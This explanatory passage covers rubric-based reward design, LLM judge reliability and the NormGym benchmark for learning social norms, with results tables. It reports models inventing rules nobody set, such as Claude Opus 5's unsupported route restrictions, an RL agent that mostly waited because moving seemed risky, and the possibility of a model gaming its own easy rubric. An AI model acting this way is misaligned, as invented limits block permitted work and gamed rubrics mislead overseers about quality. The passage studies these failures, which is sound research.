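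A rubric that only lists what an answer should contain has the same gap as a set of prescriptions without prohibitions. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found that rewards for coverage led models to write more of the desirable content but did not suppress undesirable content. The paper adds *precision*, which is roughly the share of an answer's content that it needs in order to meet the rubric, and combines it with *recall*, the share of the rubric the answer covers:

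F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall (the share of criteria met) than to precision (the share of statements that are necessary). Suppose one answer meets four of five criteria and 40% of its statements are necessary, while a longer one meets all five but only 20% of its statements are necessary. A reward for coverage alone gives the shorter answer 0.8 and the longer one 1.0. With β at 1.25, the value that gave the best balance in the paper's tests, the shorter answer scores higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.39.

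Precision can discourage padding, but it doesn't distinguish unnecessary additions from forbidden ones. Adding a patient's room number to an otherwise good answer is much worse than repeating something, so a hospital would want a separate penalty for forbidden additions.

The judge's reliability limits all of these methods. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But language-model judges in those studies also favoured longer answers and their own, and their judgements of harm could be close to chance on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. More detailed written guidance can help. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a judge's scores were significantly closer to human scores when it had explicit guidelines for scoring a model's reasoning and final answer.

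Another remedy is to combine the rubric with an overall preference score. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rubric rewards alone, a preference model's rewards alone, and both. On Arena Hard v2, adding the two rewards raised the overall score to 78.12, and treating the preference score as one more dimension alongside those in the rubric gave 78.13.

However, adding the rubric scores to the preference score can count the same quality twice. If the rubric rewards clarity and the preference model also gives clear answers higher scores, clarity gets too much weight. The paper's own method therefore removes the part of the preference score that a linear formula can predict from the rubric scores, and keeps the rest. This improved on the second combination. In the hospital, the rest might include patients' dislike of a tone that nobody thought to put in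 the rubric. It would also include the preference model's biases, since the rubric scores don't predict those either.

In these methods, a judge reads the rubric. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains the model itself to write a rubric for each request before answering and to use it as a guide. It rewards the answer for meeting a reference rubric, the model's own rubric, or both. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 39.6 on two instruction-following tests when trained with the reference rubric alone, 43.2 with its own, and 41.5 with both, so combining the rubrics was no better than using the model's own. A model rewarded for satisfying its own rubric could in principle learn to write easy ones, so someone would still have to check that the rubric matched the norm.

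### Telling a model the norm or sanctioning it

*NormGym* uses arbitrary norms, so researchers can use it to compare a model that reads the norm with one that has to learn it from sanctions. The environment is a grid with ten layouts, each representing a public place such as a café, bank or library. A newcomer shares the grid with five to nine scripted agents, each with its own goal and a shirt in one of three colours. The newcomer has to reach a target and then leave, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or wait.

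The 50 norms belong to four families:

- **Access:** where agents may go. One norm forbids everyone to leave through the left door.
- **Procedure:** how or when they may move, for instance only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination:** how they queue, for instance in a zigzag that starts to the right of the counter.
- **Allocation:** who may use what. One norm gives each shirt colour its own exit.

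The newcomer gets a reward of 10 for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for violating the norm. One violation cancels the reward for both goals, so the newcomer never gains by breaking the norm if there is a permitted way to finish. As it watches, the newcomer writes down what it believes the norm is and how confident it is.

After 200 steps in the café, the final belief is fixed. The newcomer then plays three new episodes in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen, with everyone's starting positions and goals changed. In each episode, the shortest route breaks the norm, so a model can't comply by luck. *Joint success* requires reaching both goals without breaking the norm.

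| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its success, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm rather than being unable to follow it. Four smaller open models scored 4% or less. People can do the tasks. For the 25 norms tested with human participants, the best performance on each norm averaged 88%, though a typical person would do worse.

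The models' written beliefs show how their learning went wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrote that it had to keep its distance from agents with a different shirt colour. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 moves that contradicted it without being sanctioned, and changed it only after being sanctioned itself. Claude Opus 5 often added rules that did not exist. In one case, it worked out the correct shape of a queue but also wrote that it had to leave by a particular route and keep out of certain areas. Such unsupported additions made up 43% of the rules in its final beliefs.

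A reinforcement learner did much worse with sanctions alone. The researchers trained a separate network for each norm over a million steps. In the café, adding penalties for violations and collisions cut the share of goals completed by the simpler of their two designs from 100% to 10.7%, while joint success rose from 6.7% to 8.0% of episodes. With the penalties, it spent more than half of its steps waiting, like the myopic robot that stayed at the lift. It had learned that moving was risky, but not which moves the community forbade.

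### Training models to infer a norm

The researchers then tested whether training could improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, at learning norms it had never encountered. They trained it on 33 norms and kept 17 for the test, with separate training for each family. There were four training tasks:

- **Norm selection:** the model reads what has happened so far and picks the norm from a list.
- **Compliant action:** it chooses its next move and earns a reward if the move is both permitted and as efficient as possible.
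- **Norm judgment:** it decides whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm, without seeing the resulting sanction.
- **Action and judgment:** it trains on the previous two tasks in equal shares.

For each training example, the model wrote four responses. Each earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with small adjustments for format. Training made a response more probable if it earned more than the average of the other three, and the difference was its advantage. Ignoring format, if only one response was correct, its advantage was 1 and each of the others had an advantage of −1/3.

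| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success on new norms | Goals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Norm selection | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Norm judgment | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Action and judgment | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% | 44.1% |

Training on each task improved the skill it rewarded but did little to help the model learn a new norm through interaction. Training on actions mainly helped the model reach its goals, and training on judgment alone did not change the results in the last two columns. Training on both gave the highest joint success. The model trained on both also scored 56.9% on actions and 83.6% on judgments, slightly above the models trained on only one of these tasks, although it had seen half as many examples of each.

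The improvement in joint success is less certain than it looks. With 17 norms and three episodes each, 13.7% is seven successes in 51 episodes, compared with one for compliant action. If the episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The norm judgment model was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had first trained only the models for the other tasks on records of successful, norm-following play. The comparison between compliant action and the combination is fairer because both started from the same point.

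These tasks resemble instruction and evaluation, but the model's role differs. In norm judgment it gives the evaluation instead of receiving it, and in compliant action nobody tells it the right move. A program with access to the norm assigns the rewards without error, so the experiment involves no learned reward model and no teacher whose feedback needs interpreting. It therefore can't show whether a reward model would learn a norm better from statements, ratings or both. It does offer some evidence that practising both acting and judging prepares a model better for unfamiliar norms than practising either alone. Even after training, though, the models barely revised their beliefs when they saw others sanctioned.
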